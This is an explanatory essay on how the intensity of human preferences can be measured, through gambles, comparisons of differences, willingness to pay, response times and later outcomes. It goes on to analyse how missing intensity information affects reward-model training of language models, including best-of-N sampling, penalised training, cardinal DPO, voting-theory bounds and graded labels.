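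Health researchers call this procedure a standard gamble. In *Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma*, patients chose between living in an imperfect state of health and taking a gamble that would lead to either perfect health or death within a week. The interviewer alternated between high and low chances of perfect health to find the chance at which the patient was indifferent between the two options. The patients also marked each state on a 100-millimetre line, but researchers often don't count such marks as true utilities because marking a line involves no risk.

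Marks and gambles tend to give different numbers. *Cost effectiveness of outpatient treatment for febrile neutropaenia in adult cancer patients* collected marks r between 0 and 1 from 77 patients and converted them into gamble utilities with the formula 1 − (1 − r)¹·⁶¹. A mark of 0.5 becomes 0.67, so a patient who marks the middle of the line should accept the gamble only if the chance of perfect health exceeds 67 per cent. But *Do visual analogue scale (VAS) derived standard gamble (SG) utilities agree with Health Utilities Index utilities?* warns that no single formula works everywhere, because people's attitude to risk seems to change with the context.

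Health researchers trust the gamble because it involves risk, but critics say this makes it unreliable as a measure of intensity. Suppose that B is exactly halfway between A and C in strength of preference, so its strength v is 0.5, but that this person dislikes risk and ranks gambles by the average of √v. The person is then indifferent at p = √0.5, or about 0.71. A risk-neutral person who places B at 0.71 would give the same answer. The gamble therefore identifies some increasing function of strength, but that function depends on the person's unknown attitude to risk, just as a rating depends on an unknown reporting function.

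A utility measured from gambles includes the person's attitude to risk. That is useful to a friend who has to choose between B and a coin toss between A and C on the person's behalf. It is a problem when the decision involves no risk, such as whether two answers like B are worth more than one like A and one like C. Baccelli and Mongin note that extra axioms could tie gamble utilities to preference differences, but leave open whether such axioms would be plausible. One candidate is that anyone who finds the steps from A to B and from B to C equally large must be indifferent between B and an even chance of A or C. Researchers could test this by asking the same person to compare the two steps and to compare B with the gamble.

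The calculation also assumes that people treat the stated chances as the actual chances. If someone acts as though a 10 per cent chance were 20 per cent, indifference at p = 0.1 puts B at 0.2 rather than 0.1. Donald Davidson, Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel had a related difficulty in the 1950s, when they looked for an event that people would treat as an even chance. Their subjects seemed to care whether a coin landed heads or tails, so they used a die with the nonsense syllables ZEJ and ZOJ on its faces. Even then, as Baccelli and Mongin recount, the data did not show conclusively whether the subjects maximised expected utility.

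In *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2026) asked 300 people in Britain to choose between gambles on described lives and to rate each life from 0 to 10. In half of the design, the gambles came first so that the ratings could not influence the choices. If a person is indifferent between a life they rate 6 and a gamble between lives they rate 9 and 3, the probability of getting the better life shows where the utility of a 6 falls between the utilities of a 3 and a 9.

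Cooper and colleagues argue that equal steps in perceived satisfaction don't imply equal steps in utility. Someone may see the steps from 3 to 4 and from 8 to 9 as equal and still take larger risks to gain the first. Cooper and colleagues cite one earlier study in which about 80 per cent of people chose as prospect theory predicts, distorting probabilities and giving extra weight to losses, and only 20 per cent maximised expected utility. They therefore let readers interpret any curvature in their results as either a real aversion to risk and inequality or a bias.

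### Direct comparisons of differences

We can learn about intensity without asking about risky choices by asking whether the step from A to B is a larger improvement than the step from B to C. If the person says the second step is larger, B's utility is below ½ on a scale where A is 0 and C is 1. This rules out the utilities (0, 9, 10).

We can narrow the range by looking for midpoints, as Alt did, starting with an answer halfway between A and C. Each midpoint halves the range. If B's true utility is 0.1, four midpoints place it between 1/16 and 1/8, and ten place it within a thousandth.

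Alt proved that with enough options, such comparisons fix utility up to a positive affine transformation. To see why, suppose that an increasing function h turns the person's utilities into other utilities that fit the same comparisons. A midpoint on the first scale must also be a midpoint on the second, so

h((x + y)/2) = (h(x) + h(y))/2

for any two utilities x and y. Only straight lines satisfy this condition for every x and y in a range.

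A few graded labels provide much less information. Suppose the person calls the better of two answers "much better" if the utility gap is above some threshold t, and "slightly better" otherwise. They say that B is slightly better than A, C is slightly better than B, and C is much better than A. The gaps from A to B and from B to C could be 0.1t and t, or t and 0.1t, so we can't tell which is larger. The labels are themselves ratings of the differences between answers, and the spacing between them is unknown, as it is with stars.

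More answers would help us measure intensity, but only in steps of size t. If we found an answer exactly on the border between "slightly" and "much" better than A, and then another exactly on that border relative to the first, each would be better than the last by t. Differences smaller than t would still be unidentified, because we could stretch the same part of every step and shrink the rest without changing any label.

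The usual objection is that these judgements are introspective and nothing forces people to make them carefully. Experimental economists prefer to attach real consequences to each answer, as Suppes and Winet's proposed trades of household appliances would. Baccelli and Mongin acknowledge that it may be hard to motivate people to trade truthfully, but doubt that it is harder than in lottery experiments, whose results economists accept. Comparisons of differences can also be tested for consistency, and someone answering carelessly would be unlikely to meet requirements such as Alt's, that gains add up.

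### Willingness to pay

Money offers a ready-made unit for differences. Suppose that each dollar adds the same utility however much money the person has and whichever answer they receive. Economists call such utility quasi-linear. If we measure utility in dollars, a person with m dollars and answer A has utility u(A) + m. The most that this person would pay to replace A with B is the price w at which

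u(B) + m − w = u(A) + m,

so w = u(B) − u(A). A person who would pay up to $1 to replace A with B, and up to $9 to replace B with C, has the utilities (0, 1, 10).

The assumption about money fails when payments are large compared with a person's wealth. Suppose someone has $100, and their utility from money is its logarithm. If they would pay at most $10 for one improvement and $50 for another, the utility gaps are ln(100/90) = 0.105 and ln(100/50) = 0.693. The second gap is 6.6 times the first, although the payment is five times as large. For someone with $10,000, the ratio would be 5.01. Small payments therefore give nearly correct ratios for one person, but a dollar may still mean far more to a poor person than to a rich one.

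Money is not one of the original options, so we also have to assume that its value doesn't depend on the option it comes with. Baccelli and Mongin raise this difficulty and trace it to Suppes and Luce. The assumption seems safe for answers to a factual question, but less safe for an answer that advises the person how to spend the money.

Researchers often ask people what they would pay without collecting the money. Whitfill and Slocum gathered such amounts for pairs of AI responses and acknowledge that real payments would be ideal. They also divide each labeller's amounts by that labeller's standard deviation. This removes differences in what a dollar is worth to each person, but it also removes any real differences in how much the labellers care or in how much the responses they saw differed.

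A stated payment may relate to the utility gap through an unknown function k, much as a rating relates to utility. But the utility gaps for two successive steps must add up to the gap for both together, which allows a test that single ratings do not. If k is a square root, a person with gaps of 1 and 9 will state payments of $1 and $3 for the two steps, but $3.16 for both together. If payments add up for gaps of every size, k(x + y) always equals k(x) + k(y), so k must be a straight line through zero. The payments then have the same ratios as the utility gaps, even if the person exaggerates every payment threefold. The test requires separate judgements, though, because someone who remembers saying $1 and $3 may just add them.

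### Response times

People usually decide faster when the options are further apart, which researchers call the chronometric effect. An experiment in 1931 found it for judgements of which of two lights was brighter, and later experiments found it for choices between lotteries and between foods. A common explanation is that the brain gathers noisy evidence until the evidence clearly favours one option, which happens sooner when the difference is large. The same reasoning applies when people judge which side of a threshold they are on, so someone who is delighted chooses "happy" over "unhappy" faster than someone who is barely happy.

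Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, use this effect to recover preferences from inconsistent choices. In their model, the utility difference between x and y on each occasion is a random value v with average u(x) − u(y). The person chooses x when v is positive, and chooses faster the further v is from zero.

Choice frequencies alone can mislead about which option a person prefers. In one example, a person chooses between one dollar for certain and a 1 in 20 chance of 20 dollars, and their attitude to risk varies from day to day. They take the sure dollar 60 per cent of the time, but the gamble has the higher average utility, because the utility difference is sometimes as high as 2.31 in the gamble's favour and never more than 0.83 against it. Anyone who assumed symmetric noise, as logit and probit models do, would wrongly infer that the person prefers the sure dollar.

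Response times help because each time corresponds to a distance from indifference. If differences of at least d produce choices within t seconds, then the choices of x made within t seconds are those with v ≥ d, and the choices of y made within t seconds are those with v ≤ −d. The average of v is

∫ [P(v > d) − P(v < −d)] dd, taken over all d above zero.

If the person has chosen x at least as often as y by every time limit, the bracket is never negative, so x's average utility is at least as high as y's. This holds for any distribution of the noise. In the lottery example, the fastest choices would all be for the gamble, but the person would choose the sure dollar more often overall, so the method would be inconclusive rather than wrong.

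This establishes only an order, but with symmetric noise we can also compare the sizes of differences. Suppose that a beats a reference option z 80 per cent of the time. On half of all occasions, v is above its average, u(a) − u(z). These occasions produce the fastest choices of a and account for 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 per cent, of them all. The time by which the person has made 62.5 per cent of their choices of a therefore corresponds to the average utility gap. If b beats z 70 per cent of the time, the equivalent share is 71.4 per cent. If the two times are 1.2 seconds for a and 1.8 for b, then a is further above z than b is. If the same gap always took the same time, repeating this for many pairs would give the ordering of differences that Alt's construction needs.

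Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested a version of this on 31 people choosing among 17 snacks. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) report in *Time is Knowledge* that choices against one reference snack, together with their response times, predicted about 80 per cent of the other choices, compared with 74 per cent for a logit model. When both snacks were better than the reference, or both worse, only response times could rank them, and the predictions were right about 65 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 100 per cent for the pairs whose response times differed most. Benkert and colleagues take this as a sign that equal differences in value do not produce equal response times in every pair.

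They also prove that choices and response times together identify only a combination of two unknowns, the distribution of utility differences and the function that turns a difference into a time. Suppose a person takes one second over one choice and two seconds over another. The first utility gap is twice the second if time is proportional to 1/gap, but only about 1.4 times as large if time is proportional to 1/gap². To rank two averages without assuming anything about the noise, we would need to know this function up to its unit. We can know less about the function and still identify properties that more transformations preserve, such as which of two medians is higher.

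### Response times in happiness surveys

Bond and Lang criticized happiness research because nobody knows how much happiness varies among people who give the same answer. Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, use response times to find out. Suppose that, at every time limit, more people in one group than in another have answered "happy", and fewer have answered "unhappy". If both groups have the same threshold and the same relation between distance from it and speed of response, the first group's happiness first-order stochastically dominates the second's, which rules out the reversals that Bond and Lang describe.

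To check that surveys show the chronometric effect, Liu and Netzer surveyed about 8,000 people online on happiness, trust and other attitudes, then asked them to refine each answer. Among people who first answered "rather happy", those who later chose "very happy" had given their first answer faster than those who later chose "moderately happy". The same pattern was significant at the 1 per cent level in 25 of 28 comparisons. But the refined answers explained only about half a per cent of the variation in response times in their regressions. Response times can therefore help to compare large groups, but they are very weak evidence of how happy any one person is.

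When a timed question had two possible answers, Liu and Netzer could rank the averages of all the groups they compared for attitudes to risk and for satisfaction with work and social life, but often not for patience. With three possible answers, they could not rank any groups, because a slow answer in the middle category could mean that the person was near either the upper or the lower threshold. They suggest that a timed question with two answers may be more useful than an untimed one with many. They found the evidence consistent with the broad conclusions of conventional models, although it contradicted the usual distributional assumptions in some cases.

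Benkert and colleagues applied the method to Oswald's question of whether extra income adds less happiness at higher incomes, comparing 3,743 people in three income groups. If it does, the middle group should be happier on average than a suitable mixture of the poorest and richest groups. The data were compatible with a condition that guarantees this, with p-values above 0.9, and clearly rejected the reverse condition.

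The result supports diminishing returns but does not prove them. A high p-value only means the test found no conflict. Rejecting the reverse condition doesn't rule out increasing returns either, because that condition is sufficient for them but not necessary. The comparison also assumes that the relation between distance and speed is the same in all three income groups. Benkert and colleagues adjusted each person's time for how long that person took to state their marital status, to allow for people who are generally quick or slow.

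A more serious difficulty is that some choices are fast because they are easy to judge. A reader can spot a spelling error and choose the corrected answer immediately, but may need minutes to see that a piece of medical advice is dangerous. Response times would then make the spelling error look more important, just as choice frequencies could. Comparing times only between similar tasks reduces this problem, but we have to know which tasks are similar.

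### ResponseRank

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, train reward models on the order of such signals instead of their size. Their method has four steps:

1. Group the comparisons so that the signal means roughly the same thing within each group, for example by annotator.
2. Sort each group's comparisons from the strongest signal to the weakest, such as from the fastest choice to the slowest.
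3. Add a placeholder with a fixed score of 0 at the bottom of each list.
4. Train the reward model so that the gaps between preferred and rejected responses reproduce these lists.

The model treats a list as a series of draws, in which the chance of drawing a comparison with gap s next is eˢ divided by the sum of such terms for everything not yet drawn. Suppose an annotator makes two choices, and the reward model gives the faster one a gap of 1.7 and the slower one a gap of 0.5. The probability of the observed list is

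e¹·⁷/(e¹·⁷ + e⁰·⁵ + 1) × e⁰·⁵/(e⁰·⁵ + 1) ≈ 0.42.

If the two gaps were swapped, it would be only 0.17, so training favours larger gaps for faster choices. The formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model when the list contains a single comparison. Since the method uses only the order of the signals, it collects comparisons of differences without asking for them.

In simulations where annotators worked at different speeds, ResponseRank matched the Bradley-Terry model while using 61 to 83 per cent as much data. It also recovered the relative sizes of the true utility gaps better. Kaufmann and colleagues then tested three signals of preference strength using MultiPref, a set of real comparisons in which 227 crowdworkers judged pairs of AI responses, with four annotations per pair. They measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark for reward models.

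| Signal of strength | Result compared with Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four annotators | 3.0 percentage points better |
| Annotators' own labels, "slight" or "clear" | 0.6 points better, not significant |
| Response time | Performed poorly |

Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that response times failed because annotators also had to label the strength of each preference and justify it, which added to the recorded time. Response times might work better with a simpler task, but so far they have worked in this method only in simulations.

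The gain from agreement is useful for training, but it doesn't clearly show that the model learned intensity. Agreement among four people is a choice frequency, so, as with the Bradley-Terry model, it can be high for a trivial improvement that is obvious to everyone. The benchmark also tests only whether the model rates the better response higher, not by how much. Nobody knows the true utilities of real responses, so Kaufmann and colleagues could measure utility gaps directly only in simulations.

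### External outcomes

Another way to space the points on a scale is to tie each one to a later outcome. In separate work, Bond and Lang did this with school tests, replacing each score with the education that pupils with that score later completed and the wages associated with that education. The differences between the resulting values are meaningful, but they are differences in education or wages.

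The choice of outcome can change the answer. Suppose we follow people who read answers rated two, four and five stars.

| | Two stars (A) | Four stars (B) | Five stars (C) | Position of B between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who return the next day | 20% | 50% | 60% | ¾ |
| Readers who buy a subscription | 1% | 2% | 5% | ¼ |

B is better than an even chance of A or C if we use return visits as the scale, but worse if we use subscriptions. The answers are in the same order on both scales, and we can't tell from the stars which scale has the right spacing. Bond and Lang make the same point about happiness, where using suicide rates as the scale might lead to different conclusions from using some other outcome.

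When test scores are scaled by an outcome they predict, the distances between scores still depend on the outcome's units. If three scores predict wages of $20,000, $40,000 and $80,000, the middle score is a third of the way from the lowest to the highest in dollars but halfway in the logarithm of dollars. Bond and Lang compare this to people disagreeing over whether to measure height in centimetres, the logarithm of centimetres or the exponential of centimetres.

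A school that cares about its pupils' later wages, or a company that cares about subscriptions, needs the scale borrowed from that outcome. Bond and Lang ask why researchers would not then measure the outcome itself. One reason is that ratings are available sooner, as when a test score comes years before a wage. But the score is then a forecast of wages, and the gaps between scores show how strongly a pupil prefers one result to another only if that strength is proportional to the difference in wages.

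### Assumptions and results by measurement

| Measurement | Main assumption | What becomes identified |
|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | The person maximises expected utility and takes chances at face value | Utility for choices under risk, up to a positive affine transformation |
| Ordering of many differences | Judgements are consistent, and there are enough intermediate options | Utility up to a positive affine transformation |
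| A few graded labels | The labels have the same thresholds for every pair | Some limits on the sizes of differences |
| Willingness to pay | Every dollar adds the same utility, and stated payments are proportional to real ones | One person's utility differences, in units of money |
| Choices with response times | A given gap takes the same time in every pair, and noise is symmetric | The order of average utility differences |
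| External outcome | The outcome is a straight-line function of utility | Utility differences, in units of the outcome |

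## When does missing intensity matter for training AI systems?

A reward model's scores are mainly used to pick one of several responses a system has written, or to train the language model itself. Picking the highest-scoring response requires only the order of the scores, but training usually depends on how far apart they are.

### Returning the highest-scored response

Suppose a system writes answers A, B and C to one prompt and returns the best. It returns C whether the utilities are (0, 1, 10) or (0, 9, 10), both of which fit ratings of two, four and five stars. An increasing transformation of the scores doesn't change which answer scores highest.

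In best-of-N sampling, the system draws N candidates at random from the language model. If the model writes A, B and C equally often and N is two, the system returns A only when both candidates are A, which happens one time in nine. It returns B three times in nine and C five times in nine. These frequencies are again the same under both sets of utilities.

Drawing many candidates for every prompt takes a lot of computation, so researchers have trained models to give similar results with a single draw. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) does this with an objective that uses a response's score only through its rank, the share of the starting model's responses that score lower. *InfAlign* (2024) converts scores to ranks in a similar way. An increasing transformation of the scores affects neither method.

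But the spacing between ranks depends on how often the starting model writes each response. In the example, A, B and C have ranks of 0, ⅓ and ⅔, so B is halfway between A and C under both sets of utilities. If the starting model wrote B half the time and A and C a quarter of the time each, the ranks would be 0, ¼ and ¾. The gap from B to C would then be twice the gap from A to B, with no change in anyone's preferences.

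The same happens when a reward model learns from best-of-N data, where each pair's winner is the best of N responses and its loser is an independent draw. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) proves that, without ties, the learned reward ranks all responses correctly. In the example with two candidates, the learned reward is the logarithm of a response's share among the winners divided by its share among the losers. The gap is therefore 1.10 from A to B and 0.51 from B to C, whatever the true utilities are.

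Information about intensity can help even when only the order matters. In simulations, Kaufmann and colleagues found that learning the sizes of gaps from response times also improved predictions of which option people would choose.

### Training with a penalty for change

Developers rarely train a model to give only the highest-scored response, because it could lose much of what it learned in earlier training. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, describe the standard approach, which is to maximise average utility minus a penalty for departing from the starting model. For one prompt, the objective is

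Σ π(y) · u(y) − γ Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving response y, π(y) is the trained model's, and γ is the weight of the penalty. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't bring any gain, so u(y) − γ · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every response. Therefore

π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(u(y)/γ).

Suppose the starting model gives A, B and C equally often and γ is 5. For utilities of (0, 1, 10), the three exponentials are 1, 1.22 and 7.39. Dividing each by their sum gives the first row of the table.

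| Utilities | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 10) | 10% | 13% | 77% |
| (0, 9, 10) | 7% | 42% | 51% |

Suppose the true utilities of responses A, B and C are (0, 1, 10), but the developer trains on (0, 9, 10). The trained model then gives B about three times as often as it would if trained on the true utilities, and the average true utility of its responses is 5.5 instead of 7.8.

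Adding a constant to all the utilities for a prompt makes no difference, and doubling them has the same effect as halving γ. A developer who finds γ by trial and error therefore needs to know the ratio of the gaps between utilities, but not the unit of utility. When the penalty is very small, the order of the utilities is enough again. With γ at 0.1, the model gives C more than 99.9 per cent of the time in both cases.

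Order consistency, the aim that Sun and colleagues propose for reward models, is therefore enough when a system is free to settle on the best response to each prompt, but not when it is trained with a substantial penalty.

Wang and colleagues propose a transformation that replaces each Bradley-Terry reward with the logarithm of the probability that the response beats a reference response. Suppose that two responses beat the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. Their untransformed rewards differ by 2.3, so with γ at 1, training multiplies the odds of the second response over the first by about ten. Wang and colleagues think this is far too much if the reference is already good, since a person would hardly notice the difference between the two responses. Their transformation reduces the factor to 1.01.

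They derive this transformation by defining the goal as sampling from the starting model's responses, given that they are "good", meaning better than the reference. This builds in diminishing returns without measuring anyone's utility. Diminishing returns seem reasonable for matters of style. But if a response loses to the reference only when it contains a dangerous error, reducing the losses from one in 100 to one in 1,000 could be very valuable.

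The transformation also changes how a developer combines two goals. Suppose one response beats the reference 90 per cent of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another does so 45 per cent of the time on one and 99 per cent on the other. The raw rewards add up to 4.39 for each response. After the transformation, training favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8. In experiments judged by AI evaluators, the transformed rewards gave better results than the raw ones when the model had moved equally far from its starting point, both for single goals and for the two combined.

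### Trade-offs between prompts

A language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training that improves its answers to one prompt can worsen its answers to another. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 comparisons held out of a training run. The average loss fell, but 27 per cent of the comparisons had a higher loss at the end than at the start.

A developer may have to choose between a model that answers two prompts with B and a model that answers one with A and the other with C. The first model has the higher total utility if the utilities of A, B and C are 0, 9 and 10, but the second does if they are 0, 1 and 10.

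Even if the developer knew the ratio of the gaps within each prompt, they would still need a common unit to compare gaps across prompts. When annotators judge a factual question with little noise and poems with a lot, a true gap of 0.5 on the factual question and a true gap of 2 on the poems can both appear as Bradley-Terry gaps of 1. If each prompt has two responses that are equally likely before training, and γ is 1, training on these rewards produces the better response 73 per cent of the time on both prompts. Training on the true utilities would produce it 62 per cent of the time on the factual question and 88 per cent on the poems.

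Comparisons leave a free constant for each prompt, but the constant doesn't matter in this setting. Every model has to answer every prompt, so the constants add the same amount to each model's total.

### Whitfill and Slocum's theorem

Whitfill and Slocum turn this problem into an impossibility theorem, with these assumptions:

- There are finitely many prompts and responses, and a model gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses.
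- A single developer has preferences over whole models that are complete, transitive and continuous. They are also independent, so that mixing two models with a third in the same proportions doesn't reverse the preference between them.
- The training method sees any number of comparisons, but each shows only which of two responses to the same prompt the developer prefers.

No method can then always find the model the developer likes best among those that training could produce. Suppose training could produce only two models, which differ on two prompts, and each model is better on one of them. One developer cares more about the first prompt and another cares more about the second, but they agree about which response to each prompt is better. Their comparisons are therefore identical, so the method must choose the same model for both developers, and that model is the wrong choice for one of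 them.

In Whitfill and Slocum's illustration, one model makes a correction worth 100 by fixing a serious medical error, while the other makes two small improvements worth 0.2 each. The second model wins on two of the three prompts but is much worse overall.

The axioms imply that the developer ranks models by total expected reward over all prompts. This ranking determines the rewards up to one positive multiplier shared by all prompts and a separate constant for each prompt. Comparisons within prompts determine much less about the rewards, because they stay the same even if a different increasing transformation is applied to the rewards for each prompt.

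The theorem depends on keeping comparisons within prompts. If the developer could also say which of the two models is better overall, that answer would settle the proof's example, even though it is only ordinal. Enough comparisons between models and mixtures of models would determine the rewards as far as the axioms allow, just as preferences among lotteries determine von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities. But these comparisons are difficult to make in practice. Whitfill and Slocum note that a labeller might need weeks to decide which of two complete models is better.

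The theorem also assumes that comparisons have no random error, so it doesn't rule out learning intensity from how often people choose each option. Whitfill and Slocum reject that approach separately, using their example of a spelling error and dangerous medical advice. The theorem shows only that every method fails in some cases, not how often.

### Training on willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum train the model on their labellers' stated willingness to pay, so that differences in reward match the stated amounts. They prove that if every dollar adds the same utility, this method finds the best model that training could produce, given enough data. Under that assumption, truthful amounts identify intensity and provide a common unit for all prompts.

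Five labellers made more than 25,000 judgments, using conversations from Chatbot Arena and a data set published by the AI company Anthropic. For some labels, they valued improvements relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in money. The labellers estimated that stating an amount made each judgment take 6 to 10 per cent longer. On a small set of shared examples, their agreement was about 67 per cent.

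The distribution of the amounts is weak evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. Whitfill and Slocum count it as evidence against the model because it is more peaked than a logistic curve and has thinner tails, but the model requires only that the errors in judging a given pair be logistic. It doesn't restrict how utility gaps vary from one pair to another.

They then compared direct preference optimisation (DPO) with their own version, cardinal DPO. DPO trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and the trained model's probabilities imply a reward for each response. Cardinal DPO fits these implied rewards to the stated amounts. On judgments not used in training, its rewards predicted the amounts with a 56 per cent lower mean squared error than DPO's.

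This test favours cardinal DPO, because the method is trained on willingness to pay and the test is to predict willingness to pay. If labellers stated larger amounts for longer answers regardless of the answers' value, cardinal DPO could learn this habit and predict the held-out amounts better. The result shows that the amounts contain repeatable information that plain comparisons lack, but it does not show that this information is intensity of preference.

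Another experiment used a different target. Labellers compared responses to three prompts, stated amounts for them, and also said which of two models they preferred overall, where the models differed only on those prompts. In 401 cases, cardinal DPO favoured the preferred model 90 per cent of the time and DPO 83 per cent. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, and in these cardinal DPO was right 92 per cent of the time and DPO 33 per cent. (Both count as right if the labeller is indifferent.)

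This is better evidence that the amounts reflect what matters to people. But if the same person answered both parts, they could have added up their three amounts and chosen accordingly. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several designs and expanded the one with promising results, which may make the advantage look larger than it is.

In a simulation where a known reward function supplied the labels, cardinal DPO achieved a 50 per cent higher average reward than DPO. This shows how valuable exact information about gaps would be, but the same kind of reward both labelled the data and scored the results. The final experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the real judgments.

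| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| The same, for differences in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, for differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

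Cardinal DPO did better than DPO on important differences and worse on style, as we would expect if it gave more weight to what people care about. But most of the gaps between the two methods are small, and Whitfill and Slocum give no standard errors for them. The results also vary with the penalty for departing from the starting model. With a much weaker penalty, cardinal DPO ranked 65 per cent of the pairs correctly and DPO 50 per cent. With a stronger one, both fell to 34 per cent, worse than guessing. Scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

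*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether a single utility function can explain a model's dollar-valued answers to different kinds of question, and reports that the answers are inconsistent. This is a concern for using language models to supply dollar amounts, which they could do more cheaply than people.

### Prompts as voters

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) use voting theory to reach a similar conclusion in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*. They assume that a language model has a fixed set of strategies for answering, and that further training only changes which strategy it uses for which prompt. They treat the strategies as candidates in an election and the prompts as voters. Each prompt's ballot ranks the strategies by how well they answer it.

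The table shows a case of the kind they describe, with three strategies and three prompts. A strategy earns two points for each prompt on which it ranks first, one point for each second place and none for last place, a voting rule called the Borda count.

| Strategy | Utility on prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total utility | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
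| Z | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

If the model can't tell the three prompts apart, it must use one strategy for all of them. Earlier work showed that standard training on comparisons is equivalent to the Borda count, so this training selects X. Strategy Z has the highest total but doesn't come first on any prompt.

Zhao and colleagues prove that such a problem exists for every starting model and every method of training on comparisons. With m strategies, the best model that training could produce can have an average utility higher than the trained model's by a factor that grows at least as fast as √m. The result holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, as long as there are far more prompts than strategies or distinctions the model can draw between prompts.

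Whitfill and Slocum's theorem shows that training on comparisons can miss the best model. Zhao and colleagues' theorem shows that the resulting model's utility can be lower than the best model's by a large factor. This second result requires utility to have a true zero, because adding a constant to every utility would change the factor. Zhao and colleagues supply a zero by restricting utilities to between 0 and 1. Both theorems concern the worst case and assume a model that can't give every prompt its own best response.

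Zhao and colleagues also consider noisy choices. In the usual version of the Bradley-Terry model, choice frequencies determine the utilities for each prompt up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which model is best. In the other version, where the probability of choosing i over j is uᵢ/(uᵢ + uⱼ), multiplying all the utilities for one prompt by ten changes no choice probability, so utilities for different prompts have no common unit. For this version, they prove that the possible loss is even larger and grows in proportion to m. The two versions can fit any set of choices equally well, so we can't tell from the choices whether training on them will find the best model or a very poor one.

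A little cardinal information would help a lot. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that asking a number of cardinal questions proportional to (log m)² keeps the loss within a constant factor. A labeller might answer such a question by flagging an especially bad response or by saying how strong a particular preference is.

They suspect that the problem is worst for reasoning tasks. A cautious strategy such as backtracking, in which a model returns to earlier steps to correct them, may make most answers slightly more tedious but prevent a few serious mistakes. To test this, they had an AI model choose between two correct answers to each of 50 questions, one with backtracking and one without, and it usually chose the answer without. This supports the claim that backtracking makes answers more tedious, but because both answers were always correct, the test couldn't measure how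 much backtracking helps when a direct answer would be wrong.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) applies the same measure of loss to a different problem, in which the voters are users who disagree with each other. Zhao and colleagues' result can arise without such disagreement, from a single person's preferences across many prompts.

### Fixed margins, scaled losses and soft labels

Many data sets record whether one response is "slightly better", "better" or "significantly better" than another, but developers don't always use this information. Meta collected four such levels for its Llama 3 models, then treated the top two as the same in training and discarded the rest.

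*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three common ways to include graded labels in training. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is −log σ(d), where d is the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the other, and σ is the logistic function. The last column of the table shows how strongly each method pushes d upwards when d is 1, for the strongest and weakest labels.

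| Method | Loss | Typical values, strongest label first | Push on d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin | −log σ(d − m) | m = 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.88 and 0.27 |
| Scaled loss | −w · log σ(d) | w = 3, 2, 1 | 0.81 and 0.27 |
| Soft label | −p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d) | p = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 | 0.22 and −0.08 |

Fixed margins and scaled losses always push the two rewards further apart, and they push harder when the label records a stronger preference. If all the comparisons agree, a larger gap always lowers the loss, so the final gap depends partly on when training stops. A weight of 3 in the scaled loss has the same effect as entering the comparison three times.

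Soft labels have a definite target, because the loss is lowest when σ(d) equals p. The four typical values of p, 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, correspond to gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. The largest gap is almost five times the smallest only because the developer chose 0.95 and 0.65 for the strongest and weakest labels.

In all three methods, the labels rank preferences by strength, but the developer chooses the sizes of the gaps, so the labels don't identify them. ResponseRank doesn't need these sizes because it uses only the order of the strengths, although it still assumes a form for the noise.

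### Learning the thresholds between labels

Afsharrad and colleagues estimate the numbers by ordinal regression. They treat each label, from −3 (significantly worse) to 3 (significantly better), as a rating of the difference between two rewards. They use an ordered logit model to learn the rewards and the six thresholds between labels jointly. In the symmetric version, "slightly better" and "slightly worse" lie equally far from zero.

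The scale of this model's rewards and thresholds can grow without limit. Suppose d is 1 and the correct label covers the interval from 0.5 to 1.5. The model gives this label a probability of σ(0.5) − σ(−0.5), or 0.24. If we double the rewards and thresholds, the probability rises to 0.46, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 0.99. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training example lies between the right thresholds, a larger scale always fits better.

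Perfectly consistent choices cause the same problem in the Bradley-Terry model. A large neural network may fit nearly all of its training labels, leaving hardly any errors to serve as a unit. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared thresholds. The strength of this penalty helps set the unit. The penalty may also affect the spacing of the thresholds, because squaring penalises the outer ones most.

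This method comes closer to identifying intensity than the other ways of using graded labels. The reward difference between responses A and C must equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C, so comparisons among several responses limit where the thresholds can be. But the method assumes logistic noise of the same size for every pair and the same thresholds for every prompt. If labellers call a poem "significantly better" for a small improvement but reserve those words for serious errors in medical advice, the model will overestimate the reward differences between poems.

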